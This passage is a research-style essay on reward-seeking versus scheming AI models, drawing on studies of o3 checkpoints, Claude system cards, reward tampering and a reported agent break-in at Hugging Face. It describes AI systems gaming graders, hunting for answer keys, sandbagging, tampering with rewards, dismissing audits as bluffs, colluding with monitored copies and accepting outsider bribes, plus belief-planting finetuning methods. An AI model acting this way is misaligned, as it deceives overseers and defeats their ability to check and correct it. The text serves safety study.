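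An experiment by Højmark and colleagues is harder to classify. They asked a late checkpoint of o3, a copy saved during training, for a random odd number. The prompt also contained metadata, apparently left in by accident, describing a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. It sought reward in the broad sense, and it also hacked if hacking includes disobeying a request in order to score well. Whether it was metagaming depends on whether the metadata counts as part of the scenario.

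Some combinations of these tendencies look harmless, such as metagaming and suspecting a test without hacking. *SCARCE* (2026), a study of coding agents that negotiate with one another, describes agents running on GLM-5.3 that had no time left before a deadline, so their only valid bid was zero seconds. Several suspected a test of whether they would invent a workable bid, and they honestly declared zero. One reasoned about what the graders were likely to check. We can't tell from their answers whether they cared about the graders, because zero was also the correct answer.

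In another test by Højmark and colleagues, a model had to choose between what a grader wanted and what users wanted. It chose what users wanted, and explained that graders would reward this choice.

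## What reward-seekers do when the reward is absent, flawed or within reach

A reward-seeker's behaviour is easiest to predict while people are scoring it and it has learned their criteria. Once a company deploys the model, there may be no score, the score may miss what matters, or the model may find a way to set its own score.

### When nobody is keeping score

In the gold coin example, the reward-seeker had no reason to prefer any action once the reward process was gone. Redwood Research agrees that it is unclear what a reward-seeker would do in that situation, but thinks developers may well resolve the ambiguity, for example by continuing to train the model during its everyday work. Even if they don't, the model may act as though it were still in training.

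How far it does so depends on whether it "conditions" on being in training. A conditioning model assumes it is in training, however strong the evidence against this, and tries to imagine the most likely way that could be true. A non-conditioning model weighs reward by the probability it assigns to being in training, so its other motives count for more as that probability falls.

Suppose a coding model mostly wants reward but also mildly values honest work, as much as 1 point of reward. In training, hard-coding the answers would score 10 and an honest attempt 8. The conditioning model always expects to gain 2 points by hard-coding, so it hard-codes everywhere. The non-conditioning model expects to gain only 2*p* points, where *p* is the probability it assigns to being in training. It therefore hard-codes when *p* is above one half and works honestly when *p* is lower. If its minor motive were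 a wish for power instead, the same fall in *p* would let it pursue power.

Conditioning is separate from the distinction between actual and conditional reward, because it concerns how strongly reward competes with the model's other motives.

Training may favour conditioning, because a non-conditioning model slacks off and loses reward whenever it wrongly concludes during training that it has been deployed. Redwood Research adds that this pressure may be weak. During training, the model may never be as confident that it is deployed as it will be in real deployment, so training would never penalise what it does at that level of confidence.

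If a model keeps cheating after training, we can't tell from that alone which kind of model it is. It may hard-code answers in everyday use because it assumes someone is still scoring it, or out of habit. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues distinguish exploiting a flawed task in deployment from learning to exploit a flawed reward in training, though they think the second may often cause the first.

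### When the grader can be fooled

If a grader cannot distinguish good work from work that merely looks good, a reward-seeker has no reason to do good work when faking it is easier. Alex Mallen calls such faked work "Potemkin work" in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, May 2026).

Mallen argues that AI safety research would suffer most. Research that makes AI more capable is relatively easy to check, because an experiment can show whether performance improves on a realistic benchmark. It is much harder to check whether an argument that a model is safe is sound, or whether a plan for managing future risks would work. A company that relied on reward-seekers for both could make fast progress on capabilities while its safety research looked excellent but achieved little. He allows that poor work might help if safety depends mainly on slower AI development and on humans doing the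 necessary research, since sloppy AI labour could give them more time.

Poor work on tasks that are hard to check may have other causes. Such tasks give little useful feedback in training, so a model may never have learned to do them well, even if it is trying. Or it may not be trying very hard. Mallen would usually expect a fitness-seeker to guess the ways someone might check its work and prepare for them. But low effort doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because if training penalises length and oversight is poor, a short, superficial answer may score best.

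These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when the grader improves. Mallen expects fitness-seekers to adapt after very little training, because they mainly need to update their beliefs about what earns reward. If a model's safety research improved sharply as soon as it was told that experts would check every step, it must already have had much of the skill. If its work stayed poor, it either lacked the skill or did not believe the checks would happen.

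The evidence so far supports more than one explanation. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models, without training on the tasks, scored well on the reward they could observe but poorly on hidden safety objectives. Reinforcement learning did not correct this. But the study also found that safe-looking behaviour could come from misunderstanding, so some of the failures may have had the same cause. Misunderstanding does not explain the cheating described in METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that models cheated even though they knew it went against users' intentions. Such models are not necessarily reward-seekers, however, because a habit of cheating can persist even when a model knows users dislike it.

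### When the model can change its own reward

A reward-seeker that can alter the part of the reward process it values has an obvious reason to do so. In the gold coin example, the reward-seeker went straight to the counter and set its reward to 100.

Denison and colleagues tested whether language models would do something similar in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). Uuk, Koivula and colleagues describe the experiment in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). The models trained on a series of tasks that became progressively easier to game, then faced tasks outside that series in which they could rewrite their own reward function. Some did, although their training had not explicitly taught them to. They did so in less than 1% of cases, but neither retraining them on behaviour without gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated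 the behaviour.

Such a low rate suggests that the training did not produce pure reward-seekers. A model that cared only about the stored number should have changed it nearly every time it knew it could. Perhaps the models rarely noticed the opportunity, or reward was one weak motive among several. They may also have learned a general habit of looking for whatever determines the score and changing it, without valuing the score itself.

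Uuk and colleagues judge it "weakly plausible" that models tend to hack rewards, their term for a claim that has evidence behind it, but evidence with serious weaknesses. The main weakness of Denison's experiment is its artificial series of tasks. It showed that models *can* go from simple gaming to tampering, but not how readily they would do so after ordinary training. The review covers only models released up to mid-2025.

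### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. Nobody had designed the test to produce such an attack. OpenAI at first reported that the agents wanted to steal the solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's later *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains that some of the test's problems were impossible. The agents had found ways to cheat and were trying to get the scorer to accept them, and the attack became part of that effort.

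Reward-seekers would be interested in the scorer, but so would other models. A model that wanted to finish its task might have treated the scorer's acceptance as proof that it had finished. Training might also have instilled a habit of examining the scorer whenever a problem looks impossible. A model that wanted a good score so that it could gain power or be deployed would have had the same reason to study how the test worked. Unlike a training reward, a test score doesn't necessarily change a model's weights, so a terminal reward-seeker would have cared about the score only if it treated the score as its reward or assumed that it was in training.

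One agent's behaviour is especially hard to explain as a desire for its own reward. Mother Jones reports that it wrote about obeying the collective, hesitated, and then apparently agreed to try an experiment that would make its own attempt fail. A model that valued only the reward for its own attempt would have refused. Such a model might have agreed if it believed the whole group shared one reward, because the group's work would then have been a single episode.

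The record is also uncertain evidence of motive. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to search the vast amount of data. They noticed no specific lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. Before this investigation, METR had called for independent researchers to examine the motives behind such incidents and how training produces them. The finding about the scorer shows what the agents were trying to learn, but not whether they valued the score for its own sake.

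### How the episode limits ambition

The length of the episode limits how much power a reward-seeker has reason to seek. Carlsmith supposes that no AI will be able to seize control of the reward process for at least six months. A reward-seeker whose episode is shorter than that gains nothing by preparing for such a takeover. It would even have a reason to report other AIs that were planning one, if doing so earned it reward within the episode.

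Short-term goals also tend to need fewer resources. Carlsmith compares a model that wants as many paperclips as possible across all of time and space with one that has to make between three and five before 5 p.m. today. The second model has little need to take over. But even a model with a modest goal, such as answering a maths problem, might use enormous computing resources to check its answer again and again if it wants to be completely certain.

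A similar wish for certainty could lead a reward-seeker to seize power even though people could easily give it everything it wants. Suppose it has a 95% chance of full reward if it leaves the scoring to its developers, while taking control brings full reward if it succeeds and none if it fails. It does better to take control only if its chance of success is above 95%. Redwood Research is somewhat sceptical that a desire for reward on one episode would motivate taking over the world. But it expects that sufficiently capable models would find enforcing the outcome they want more reliable than depending on unpredictable humans.

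This option matters only if the model has enough time to use it. A model that gets its reward after building one training environment probably can't overthrow anyone first, but a model that treats its whole deployment as a single episode might. Companies want AI systems that can carry out long projects, so they may train them on long episodes. Training during everyday use could also lead a model to treat its whole deployment as one episode, if the training credits each action for its estimated contribution to the deployment's overall success.

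Rewarding a model for long-term results doesn't always lengthen its episode. In an example from Carlsmith, a company wants long-term profit, so it rewards a model today for actions that supervisors think will produce that profit. A reward-seeker cares about the supervisors' forecast, so it only needs to impress them until they give the score. A different model might learn to care about the profit itself and could then plan years ahead.

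Carlsmith also warns about rewards that developers can edit later. Suppose a model scores 10 on Monday, but an auditor finds a fault on Friday and cuts the score to 2, and the developers train on the corrected score. Events between Monday and Friday then affect the update, so the episode lasts at least until Friday. If the auditor can change the score at any time, a model whose goal is to keep it at 10 must always guard it, which gives the model a reason to gain power and hold it indefinitely. Carlsmith would not class this model as a reward-seeker, because its goal extends too far into the future, but he considers it a close relative. The danger is awkward for developers because reviewing old scores is otherwise a sensible way to catch cheating.

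### Rewards from outsiders

An outsider could also promise to raise a model's old score later. Redwood Research worries that other people or AIs could use reward to turn a model against its developers, because reward takes so few resources to provide. The model would have little reason to doubt that an outsider who gained control would keep the promise, since doing so would take almost no resources. The model would mainly be unsure whether the outsider could gain control at all.

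Suppose a reward-seeker discovers that another AI is planning to take over the company's computers. Reporting the plan would earn 8 points. The other AI offers 100 points for silence if the takeover succeeds, which the model thinks is 10% likely. Silence is then worth 10 points on average, so the model keeps quiet. The offer fails if points beyond the first 10 have no value to the model, because a 10% chance of 10 points is worth only 1. It also fails if the model counts only rewards received before the episode ends and the other AI can't deliver the points until afterwards.

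An outsider might influence a reward-seeker without contacting it. The model could reason that whoever eventually holds power may later reward the AIs that helped. It might also suspect that it is in a simulation, run by a future AI to reward models that assist a takeover. Redwood Research finds it plausible, but quite uncertain, that such distant incentives would influence models. A model that responded to them might undermine its developers much as a schemer would, even though it wanted only reward.

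### Drift towards longer-term goals

A reward-seeker may also stop seeking reward. Redwood Research doubts that a desire for reward would survive much reflection, partly because the concept applies poorly to many situations. A model that controls the whole reward process, or learns that nobody is training it any more, may not know what seeking reward would mean. It might then start thinking about what it really wants, with unpredictable results.

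A very ambitious task could prompt similar changes, and so could a cover-up. A model might hide a fault to protect its score, then have to hide the evidence that it did so. Each step would make discovery worse for the model and give it more reason to resist human oversight.

If long-term goals arise, they may have an advantage over short-term ones. A model that wants something far in the future has a reason to recruit other copies of itself, while a model that wants reward now has little reason to spread that desire. Only one copy needs to develop a long-term goal, because it could pass the goal on through stored memories, shared code or messages. Redwood Research's example of a trait spreading this way is the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

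The advantage is not certain, however. Redwood Research acknowledges that reflection also has near-term effects, so short-term motives may give a model a reason to influence the outcome too. Training during everyday use would help to prevent drift, since the model's behaviour would have to keep earning reward and the meaning of "reward" would be clear. But a model with a new long-term goal could still behave well most of the time and act on the goal only when it was safe to do so. The whole account is speculative, and Redwood Research wants experiments to test, among other things, how reward-seekers respond to strong evidence that they are no longer in training.

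### Why schemers may be more dangerous

Carlsmith considers schemers the most dangerous of the model types he describes. He compares the types during an early period when AI systems are roughly as capable as humans. These systems can't yet take over, but they could do a great deal of valuable safety research. The most important questions in this period are whether a model shows people what it can do and whether it sabotages their work.

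Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than one can. Suppose developers want to know whether a particular computer can be hacked to display a blue banana. They don't know how to do it, but they can see whether the banana appears and give full reward if it does. A reward-seeker will try its best, because it would get less reward if it failed on purpose. A schemer might fail on purpose to make the developers underestimate it, and the developers couldn't correct it by showing it the right method.

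Schemers may also sabotage safety work while humans are still in control, for a benefit that comes much later. They might hide a weakness in a company's code that would help them escape, or produce safety research designed to fail during a takeover. A reward-seeker's research might also be bad, but its flaws would be ones that help it score well. Carlsmith compares the reward-seeker's work to buggy software that impresses a naive supervisor, and the schemer's to software that secretly embezzles from the company, which is worse even though the supervisor might miss both problems.

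Schemers may not sandbag or commit sabotage very often. Sandbagging on a task that people can check always lowers a schemer's reward, and sabotage usually does too. If developers caught a schemer, they could study it and use it to warn others. A cautious schemer might therefore behave well until it was almost certain of escaping detection, and until then it would be about as safe as a reward-seeker.

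The reassuring features of reward-seekers also have limits:

| Reassuring feature | Why a reward-seeker has it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't plan for power years ahead | Only reward on the current episode counts | The episode is very long, old scores remain open to change, or the model's goals drift |
| Shows its full ability on tasks people can check | Failing on purpose costs reward | Hiding ability now earns more reward later in the same episode |
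| Doesn't sabotage work for a later benefit | The benefit comes after the episode | An outsider offers a reward that the model counts, or the model also has long-term goals |
| Reveals its motive early, for example in an honest test | The current episode is its only chance of reward | It distrusts the offer, or training has taught it to hide |

The second feature depends on where the episode ends. Suppose a single episode includes a test on Monday and four days of work whose targets depend on the test result. A reward-seeker might do badly on Monday to get easier targets and earn more reward overall. Carlsmith's argument therefore requires the episode to end with the task that people are checking.

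The fourth feature can disappear because developers respond to what they see. If they catch a model tampering with its reward and train it not to, it may learn to tamper only when it expects nobody to find out. Redwood Research also warns that repeated training of this kind could replace a visible reward-seeker with an influence-seeker or a schemer. A company racing its competitors might keep training until it saw no more misbehaviour, and then deploy whichever model was left.

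Real models may also combine a desire for reward with other goals. Carlsmith thinks the useful question is whether such a model is enough of a schemer to behave in the ways that make schemers dangerous. According to Redwood Research, even a slight wish for long-term power could be enough for sabotage. Suppose a model values the chance to plant a hidden weakness in some code as much as a tenth of a point of reward. It would still take an openly offered 10 points, and so look like an ordinary reward-seeker. But it would also plant the weakness if it could do so without losing any reward.

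## Tests, reasoning traces and activations that separate the classes

To find out which goal such a model has, developers need a situation in which different goals lead to different actions, because watching its ordinary work would not reveal the goal. The model also has to believe that the situation is real. If it suspects a test, its choice may reflect only what it thinks the testers hope to see.

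Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, describes what Mythos 5 did in a simulated pharmacy. It found that a machine was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, with no pharmacist on duty. The model recognised "a classic agentic safety test", considered what the correct behaviour for the test would be, and decided to alert someone without intervening itself. Either a model that cared about the patient or one that only wanted to pass the test might have made the same decision.

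### Honest tests and traps

An honest test relies on a real offer, whereas a trap tries to fool a model into revealing a goal it would otherwise hide, for instance by making it believe that now is a good time to escape. Carlsmith's *Why focus on schemers in particular?* takes the idea of honest tests from Karnofsky (2023) and suggests two versions for reward-seekers. Developers can let the model manipulate every part of the process that assigns its reward, or they can give it credible evidence that dishonest or harmful behaviour will earn reward in this episode.

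A sufficiently advanced model may notice traps. Traps also make honest tests harder to run, because a model that knows its developers have deceived it before has less reason to trust their next offer.

### An offer of control over the score

Redwood Research describes an honest test that gives a model full control over its weights and training inside an isolated container. To see how each class would respond, suppose developers put a copy of a coding model in such a container and ask it to fix a bug. A good fix scores 10 points. The model can instead find the stored score and set it to any number up to 100, which the container's training program will then use. The model has time to do only one of these. The developers also tell it, truthfully, that they may not deploy it if they dislike what it does.

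Suppose also that shorter programs usually scored better in training, so a misgeneralised model might have come to value short code. The program contains a long section that works and has nothing to do with the bug.

| Model | Likely choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Saint that values working code | Fixes the bug | Changing the score would leave the bug in place |
| Misgeneralised model that values short code | Deletes the long section | The deletion shortens the program more than a repair would |
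| Reward-seeker | Sets the score to 100 | 100 points is more than 10, and later deployment doesn't matter to it |
| Schemer | Uncertain; often fixes the bug | Looking harmless may bring it more power later |

The test needs a time limit because a saint that had finished the repair would lose nothing by also changing the score. Without the long section, the misgeneralised model might fix the bug, just as the saint does.

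Carlsmith gives two reasons why honest tests work less reliably on schemers than on reward-seekers. First, developers know what to offer a reward-seeker, but they don't know what a schemer wants. They could give it a secure computing cluster to use as it likes, but the cluster might be useless for its goal. Second, even if the cluster were useful, the schemer might expect to achieve far more by escaping later. A reward-seeker has no such prospect to weigh against the offer.

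A schemer could also set the score to 100 to pass as a reward-seeker, if it thought developers would find a reward-seeker less worrying. The test is therefore better at finding reward-seekers than at ruling out schemers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers consider a saint, a reward-seeker and a schemer equally likely. A saint never changes the score, a reward-seeker trusts the offer enough to change it 60% of the time, and a schemer changes it 10% of the time.

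| | Before the test | If the model changes the score | If it fixes the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint | 33% | 0% | 43% |
| Reward-seeker | 33% | 86% | 17% |
| Schemer | 33% | 14% | 39% |

If the model fixes the bug, the developers should be *more* worried than before that it is a schemer. If it changes the score, the result is alarming but also useful. Carlsmith points out that developers who have verified that a model is a reward-seeker know which incentives it will respond to. As long as they keep control of it, they can give it tasks whose results they can check.

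### When the model doesn't believe the offer

Redwood Research considers it highly plausible that a model would distrust the developers. They might interrupt the model as soon as it misbehaves, then train against what it did. Suppose an interruption means a score of 0. If the model assigns probability *p* to the offer being genuine, changing the score yields 100*p* points on average, while the repair yields 10. A reward-seeker therefore changes the score if *p* is above 10%. If the highest score it could set were only 12, *p* would have to be above about 83%. A generous offer can therefore overcome a lot of distrust, unless the generosity itself makes the model suspicious.

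Developers could make their offers more credible by building a reputation for honesty or by training the model to believe them, but Redwood Research warns that both may fail. Training against the result of the test is worse, because a reward-seeker may learn that such offers are not genuine. If the reward-seeker in the example changed the score only 5% of the time after such training, a repair would leave the three probabilities at about 35%, 33% and 32%. The test would barely distinguish the three classes, even though the model's goal had not changed.

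Other evidence depends less on trust. Developers can keep some high-quality checks out of training and use them only to look for reward hacking. They can also watch for real attempts to seize control of the reward. Redwood Research expects that developers of a reward-seeker would quite likely notice some kind of misalignment before the model became dangerous, though they might not be able to distinguish it from scheming. A schemer might also hack its reward if training would otherwise replace it with a model that did.

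Developers can also have one copy of a model monitor another. A reward-seeking monitor is rewarded for accurate reports and gains nothing by protecting the copy, so Redwood Research expects it to report misbehaviour. A schemer might stay silent if both copies share a long-term goal, and a deployment influence-seeker might do so because a report could lead the company to withdraw the model they both run on. This test fails if the misbehaviour is too subtle for the developers to confirm, because a reward-seeker would then expect no reward for reporting it. A capable copy might also persuade or manipulate the monitor. A saint trained to monitor accurately would report the copy too, so a report alone doesn't show that the monitor is a reward-seeker.

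### The odd number and the stray note

The o3 checkpoint answered 4 when asked for an odd number, because a stray note described a grader that rewards even ones. This choice is much like the one in these tests. Naming an odd number needs no skill, so a wrong answer can't come from lack of ability.

One such answer might still be a quirk of the prompt, so researchers working with the o3 checkpoints varied the environment. They used a version in which the user asked for an even number and a hint favoured odd ones. They compared an early checkpoint, a late one from the end of the same capabilities training, and the released o3, which had also had safety training. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the other two across a range of wordings. It still did so when the researchers renamed the "reward" field, or when they wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming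 language, and the model had to decode it by reasoning alone.

The researchers then told the model, with increasing emphasis, that they did not want it to use the hint and that doing so would be misaligned. The late checkpoint still sometimes used it. Warnings about audits had some effect, but the checkpoint still followed the hint in some runs even when an audit was almost certain. When told that people would read its reasoning if it used the hint, it sometimes concluded that this was a bluff.

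Højmark and colleagues give other examples from the same training run. One model found a file called grader.py in its workspace, saw that it checked for a particular way of processing text, and added that pattern to code that didn't need it. Another model stated that evaluators and graders were its ultimate priority, above the user's instructions. The researchers picked these examples by hand as the clearest cases.

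They also measured how common such behaviour was. The early and late checkpoints reasoned explicitly about satisfying a grader in 30–32% of transcripts, and their final actions targeted the grader in 39–42%. Another language model labelled the transcripts, and Højmark and colleagues call its labels noisy. Because the tests were designed to elicit the behaviour, the figures do not estimate how often o3 acts this way in normal use.

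When the checkpoints could run commands on a computer, they searched for grading scripts, rubrics or answer keys in roughly a quarter to a third of these tests, and the late checkpoint searched more often. Højmark and colleagues also counted cases where the model came across such a file while doing its task and then inspected it, so a search does not in itself show an intention to cheat. A programmer might also open the tests to understand a task.

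### Why reasoning traces are weak evidence

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer. If the labels are right, the difference between the two rates above means that at least 7% of transcripts contained a grader-targeted action without explicit reasoning about satisfying the grader. A trace that never mentions a grader therefore does not prove that the model ignored one. A model may also learn to disguise its reasoning if developers penalise what it writes.

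Explicit reasoning about a grader is also weak evidence, because it can appear alongside reasoning about other goals. Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 checkpoints often went back and forth at length over what an environment was and what its designers wanted. A trace might contain arguments for pleasing the grader, pleasing the user and passing a hidden test, followed by an action that fits two of them. The researchers could rarely tell which argument had produced the action.

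Occasionally the connection is clearer, as in one test where the late checkpoint had learned from its prompt that graders preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. It first reasoned that it needed double quotes to score well. It then suspected that the test was checking whether it would obey a higher authority even if that lowered its grade, and it submitted single quotes. If we counted only actions, we would record this as a choice against the grader, even though the model may have been trying to please a different grader that it had inferred.

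The same problem can change the overall result. OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 favoured the stated grader over two other authorities by 19 and 40 percentage points when the preferences appeared in the user's message. When Højmark and colleagues added a short passage encouraging it to think about the test, the differences became −9 and −5 points. They don't conclude that the passage removed a desire for reward. GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict as a test fairly often in this setup, and it may also trust users' claims less than developers'.

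The measures also gave conflicting results on whether o3 became more focused on graders during training. It searched for grading files more often, but explicit reasoning about graders and actions aimed at them stayed roughly flat in the tests designed to elicit them. In five other prompt-based tests, the early checkpoint scored higher in two, the late one scored higher in two, and they tied in one. Højmark and colleagues think that reward-seeking did increase but was hidden by o3's growing speculation about the tests. They acknowledge that these signals would look much the same if it had not increased. Their stronger evidence for an increase comes from experiments that changed the model's beliefs through further training.

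### What activations add

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They can show that a model represents a grader even when it doesn't write about one. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes its tendency to reason about grading as a trend worth watching, with "only modest behavioral effects".

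For the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic also tested whether the awareness affected behaviour. It used a different version of the model and warns that results for the final version could differ significantly. The main tool was a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into a written description of what they seem to represent. Anthropic applied it at 50 random points in each transcript from a range of coding tasks. Another Claude model then judged whether any awareness was "nominal", meaning the tested model merely registered that a grader existed, or "exploitative", meaning it considered how to satisfy the grader.

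Most of the awareness was nominal. Exploitative awareness occurred almost only in tasks that Anthropic had classed as high-risk for "grader hacking", in which a model exploits another model that judges its work. Both kinds became more common in those tasks during training. A separate monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes.

These descriptions can contain inventions, so Anthropic checked them with probes. A probe is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to some concept. To find one, Anthropic took the activations at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of a similar sentence stating that a grader would judge the code. The difference between them is a vector *v*. If *h_t* is the model's activation at point *t* and *h̄* is the average activation, the probe's reading is

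$$\text{reading}_t=\frac{(h_t-\bar h)\cdot v}{\lVert h_t-\bar h\rVert\;\lVert v\rVert}$$

The reading is high when the activation differs from the average in the direction of *v*. In the high-risk tasks, readings were higher in transcripts that the written descriptions had marked as grader-aware. Sparse autoencoders, a third method that looks for recurring features in activations, failed to detect grader awareness. Anthropic suspects the concept is too complex for the available features.

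A model can know that a grader exists without caring about its verdict, as a saint might, so detecting this awareness doesn't reveal the model's motive. Anthropic therefore used steering to weaken the grader-related directions in the model's activations while it worked, keeping the changes small enough that they barely affected output quality. In the text it wrote for users, the model then less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct or announced that it was following instructions. The reward for its behaviour in these tasks also fell, most of all when Anthropic weakened the direction that most specifically represented exploiting a grader.

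So the model's representation of the grader helped cause behaviour that earned reward, at least for these habits. That is close to reward-seeking in the broad sense, but it doesn't show that the model valued the reward. Training could have taught it to advertise its conduct whenever a task looked graded. In that case, weakening its sense of being graded would also remove the habit. Steering mostly changed how the model presented its work and left its solutions largely the same. Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour.

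Anthropic also found little grader awareness in transcripts from internal use, so the model seems to distinguish training from deployment. But when Anthropic edited training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits and the reward declined while grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else in the prompts must have contributed to the habits. To test whether grader awareness also makes a model more willing to cheat, Anthropic suggests strengthening that awareness and looking for more exploitative behaviour, but it did not run this experiment.

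Anthropic had already included a section on grader awareness in the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports "no new concerning alignment properties". This is a judgement about the model's overall safety and does not establish what the model is aiming at.

### Confusion as a rival explanation

A model that seems to pursue reward may instead have misunderstood what the user wants. If a prompt says "give an odd number" beside a note that rewards even ones, a reader might reasonably wonder which is the real instruction. Researchers can test for confusion by changing or removing one detail at a time (ablation) and seeing whether the behaviour persists.

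In one test, o3 and DeepSeek's R1 answered arithmetic questions. According to the documentation they were given, the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50% and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic. Both models sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. They may have wanted to be deployed or to keep their abilities, or they may have read the passage as a hint that the user wanted a low score.

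The investigators tried to remove the confusion without changing the consequences. Among other edits, they added a note to the file's history explaining that the passage was an internal policy that models were not supposed to see. The policy still applied, but the passage no longer looked like an instruction. Both models stopped failing deliberately, and the investigators concluded that confusion explained the earlier failures.

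A researcher who had studied o3 in a similar environment disputed this. In his team's experiments, o3 failed on purpose when success would make it lose deployment or knowledge, but not when success had unrelated consequences. It did so with many versions of the prompt that never mentioned deployment, so a misleading prompt could not explain all of the behaviour. The investigators agreed that they had worded their conclusion about o3 too strongly, but remained confident about R1. The researcher claimed only that *some* of o3's behaviour was aimed at avoiding those consequences.

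He also argued that one can nearly always find a combination of changes that makes bad behaviour disappear. The investigators replied that they had developed their changes on R1, chosen them specifically to reduce confusion, and applied them to o3 without searching for ones that worked. That makes their result more informative than one found by such a search. But a note about an internal policy might also make a model more cautious about failing on purpose, so the change may have affected more than confusion.

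Ablations can also mislead when a model has several motives, because removing one may have little effect as long as another is enough to produce the behaviour. The same investigators asked Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to improve an email in which a company based in Myanmar sought investment. The company's files revealed that its main client was using the product for surveillance. The model raised the problem in 65% of runs. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden lowered this only to 59%, which suggests that the country hardly mattered. But after the investigators had removed several other reasons for concern, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%.

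This matters for reward-seeking because a model might follow a grader's hint partly from confusion and partly from a desire for reward. In the number task, the late o3 checkpoint kept using the hint in some runs after the researchers had plainly said they didn't want it to. Simple confusion doesn't explain those runs well. But the model sometimes argued itself into believing that the developers secretly wanted it to be cunning, and it is hard to say whether that is confusion or an excuse. Asking the model may not help. In another of the researchers' environments, Kimi K2 Thinking called its use of a secret file legitimate 80% of the time when asked about its own actions, but never when asked about the same transcript as an outside observer.

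### Can any test separate terminal from instrumental reward-seeking?

Even if confusion were ruled out, a model might want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues use a broad definition that covers both. Traces and activations don't separate the two either, because a schemer has as much reason to think about the grader as a terminal reward-seeker does.

A researcher who studied the late o3 checkpoint says people commonly assumed that it was just a reward-seeker and found this reassuring. He thinks nobody can currently tell whether it was. The usual way to find out would be an honest test, but almost any question about reward led the model to speculate at length about what the environment was really for and what its designers wanted it to think. It never settled on a view of the test's offer, so its choice could provide little evidence about its goal.

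Another researcher replied that the crude use of the grading hint was something like an honest test. A schemer or a deployment influence-seeker should avoid such an obvious hack, because developers can easily notice the tendency and train it away, while a model that cares only about the current episode has no reason to avoid it.

The first researcher doubted that the model would expect the hack to work against it. The checkpoint had received only capabilities training, so it had not yet been penalised for seeming misaligned. It could also have reasoned, correctly in his view, that developers would not undertake expensive retraining because of a toy task. OpenAI released o3 even though it still hacks rewards. He added that a model that once sought reward to gain power might come to rely on reward-seeking as a rule of thumb, and would then rarely need to think about power. The other researcher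 accepted that o3 was not the most encouraging example and that its reasoning was messy, but still thought the hack was a very bad idea for a coherent schemer.

Which side is right depends on what the model expected to lose. If it believed that using the hint could get it retrained or withdrawn, its choice is good evidence that it didn't care about the future. If it expected no consequences, a schemer would have had little reason to behave differently. The audit warnings were meant to make the model expect consequences, but it sometimes dismissed the threat of human review as a bluff, so they don't resolve the disagreement.

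The first researcher does not believe that this checkpoint was pursuing a coherent long-term plan, mainly because it could not do long tasks. That is a reason to doubt that it was a dangerous schemer, but it rests on the model's limited abilities rather than a test of its motives, so it will not apply to more capable models. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* proposes changing what a model believes about the grader's power over its future, which would test the motive more directly. But the model would have to accept what it was told about the grader, which the late o3 checkpoint often did not.

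## Changing what a model believes the grader rewards

A model may distrust what a prompt tells it about a grader, but researchers can also change its beliefs before the test through extra training. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two copies of the same model to hold opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards. They then compared the copies on tasks whose prompts didn't mention the grader's preferences. If the copies differ only in this belief, any difference in their behaviour is caused by it.

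### Planting a belief

The technique is called synthetic document finetuning. Researchers describe an imaginary world in which some claim is true. A language model breaks the description into facts and expands them into thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. The researchers then finetune the model they want to study, meaning they train it further to predict the text of these documents.

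Højmark and colleagues used about 4,600 documents, or ten million tokens, for each claim. Many of the claims were about list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. The usual alternative is a for-loop that adds one item at a time. In one document, a script for an instructional video, the presenter says that solutions with list comprehensions pass 96% of the quality checks used in training.

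The documents describe what graders and people prefer, but never how AI models respond. If they did, a model might imitate the models it had read about, and the change in its behaviour would be no evidence about its motives.

In early trials, models could answer questions about the planted beliefs but often failed to act on them. The researchers therefore removed the prefix on each document and the ordinary text mixed into the training data. The standard method includes both to stop models from bringing up planted facts when they are irrelevant.

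### Why one belief is not enough

Suppose a model learns from documents that its grader prefers comprehensions, and it starts to use them. It may be seeking the reward, it may have inferred that users like comprehensions, or the documents may have made comprehensions more salient.

Such inferences spoiled the researchers' preliminary experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European Union regulation favouring comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the regulation, so it used comprehensions. Across these experiments, models changed their behaviour by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers could not tell from the size of the change whom a model was trying to please. Højmark and colleagues call this problem belief transfer.

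Contrastive synthetic document finetuning teaches a model that the grader and users have conflicting preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, and the other copy learns the reverse. A copy that remembers both preferences can't satisfy the grader and the users with the same program. Both copies read equal amounts about comprehensions and loops, so any general effect of reading about them should be similar in both and cancel out in the comparison.

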